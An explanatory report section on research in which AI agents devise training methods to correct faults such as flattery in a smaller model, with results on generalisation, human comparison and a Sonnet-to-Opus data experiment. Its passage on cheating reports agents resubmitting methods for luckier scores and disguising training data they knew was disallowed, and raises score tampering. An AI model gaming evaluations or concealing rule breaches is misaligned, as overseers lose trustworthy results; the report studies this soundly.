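The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. A method that closed 60% of the gap on all three of its benchmarks would score 60%. One that closed 90% on two and nothing on the third would score zero, although its ordinary average would also be 60%. This scoring penalizes neglect of any one benchmark, but it protects only what the benchmarks measure.

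For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's behavior on a benchmark that the agents hadn't known about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize, as one would expect if a single benchmark is a poor proxy.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods, and gave each of them up to eight hours. On the seven problems these people worked on, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck.

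The rules didn't allow the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, so 74% of their methods used answers the small model had produced itself. For flattery, nearly all of them trained the model on its own more honest answers. This is some of the better evidence for the claim about human data, because the model could already behave well and training only had to make that behavior more common. But the small model didn't move towards that behavior by itself. People had decided which behaviors counted as failures, and the benchmarks set the direction for the agents.

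A smaller experiment came closer to a system that improves its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best attempt used around 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an audit in which an AI tries to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's released version, which had full training, scored 72%. But the early version had already had some training in good behavior, and Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

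Correcting one fault can make another worse. Chen and colleagues mention Africa and Mani's finding that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen its existing bad tendencies. Chen's team therefore had Sonnet work on all ten problems together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse.

Some of the agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods the agents submitted in the main experiments. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some, an agent disguised training data that it knew the rules didn't allow. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues say that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

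So AI systems can already help pull a model back towards a standard people have set, at least for faults that people know about and can measure. This could make Christiano's kind of repair work in practice, if it keeps up with new errors. Chen and colleagues worry that it might not, because some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and each attempted fix would take much longer to test than a half-hour training run. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a self-improving system would need to become more capable. People also chose the ten problems and approved the benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show what standard the agents would have chosen for themselves.
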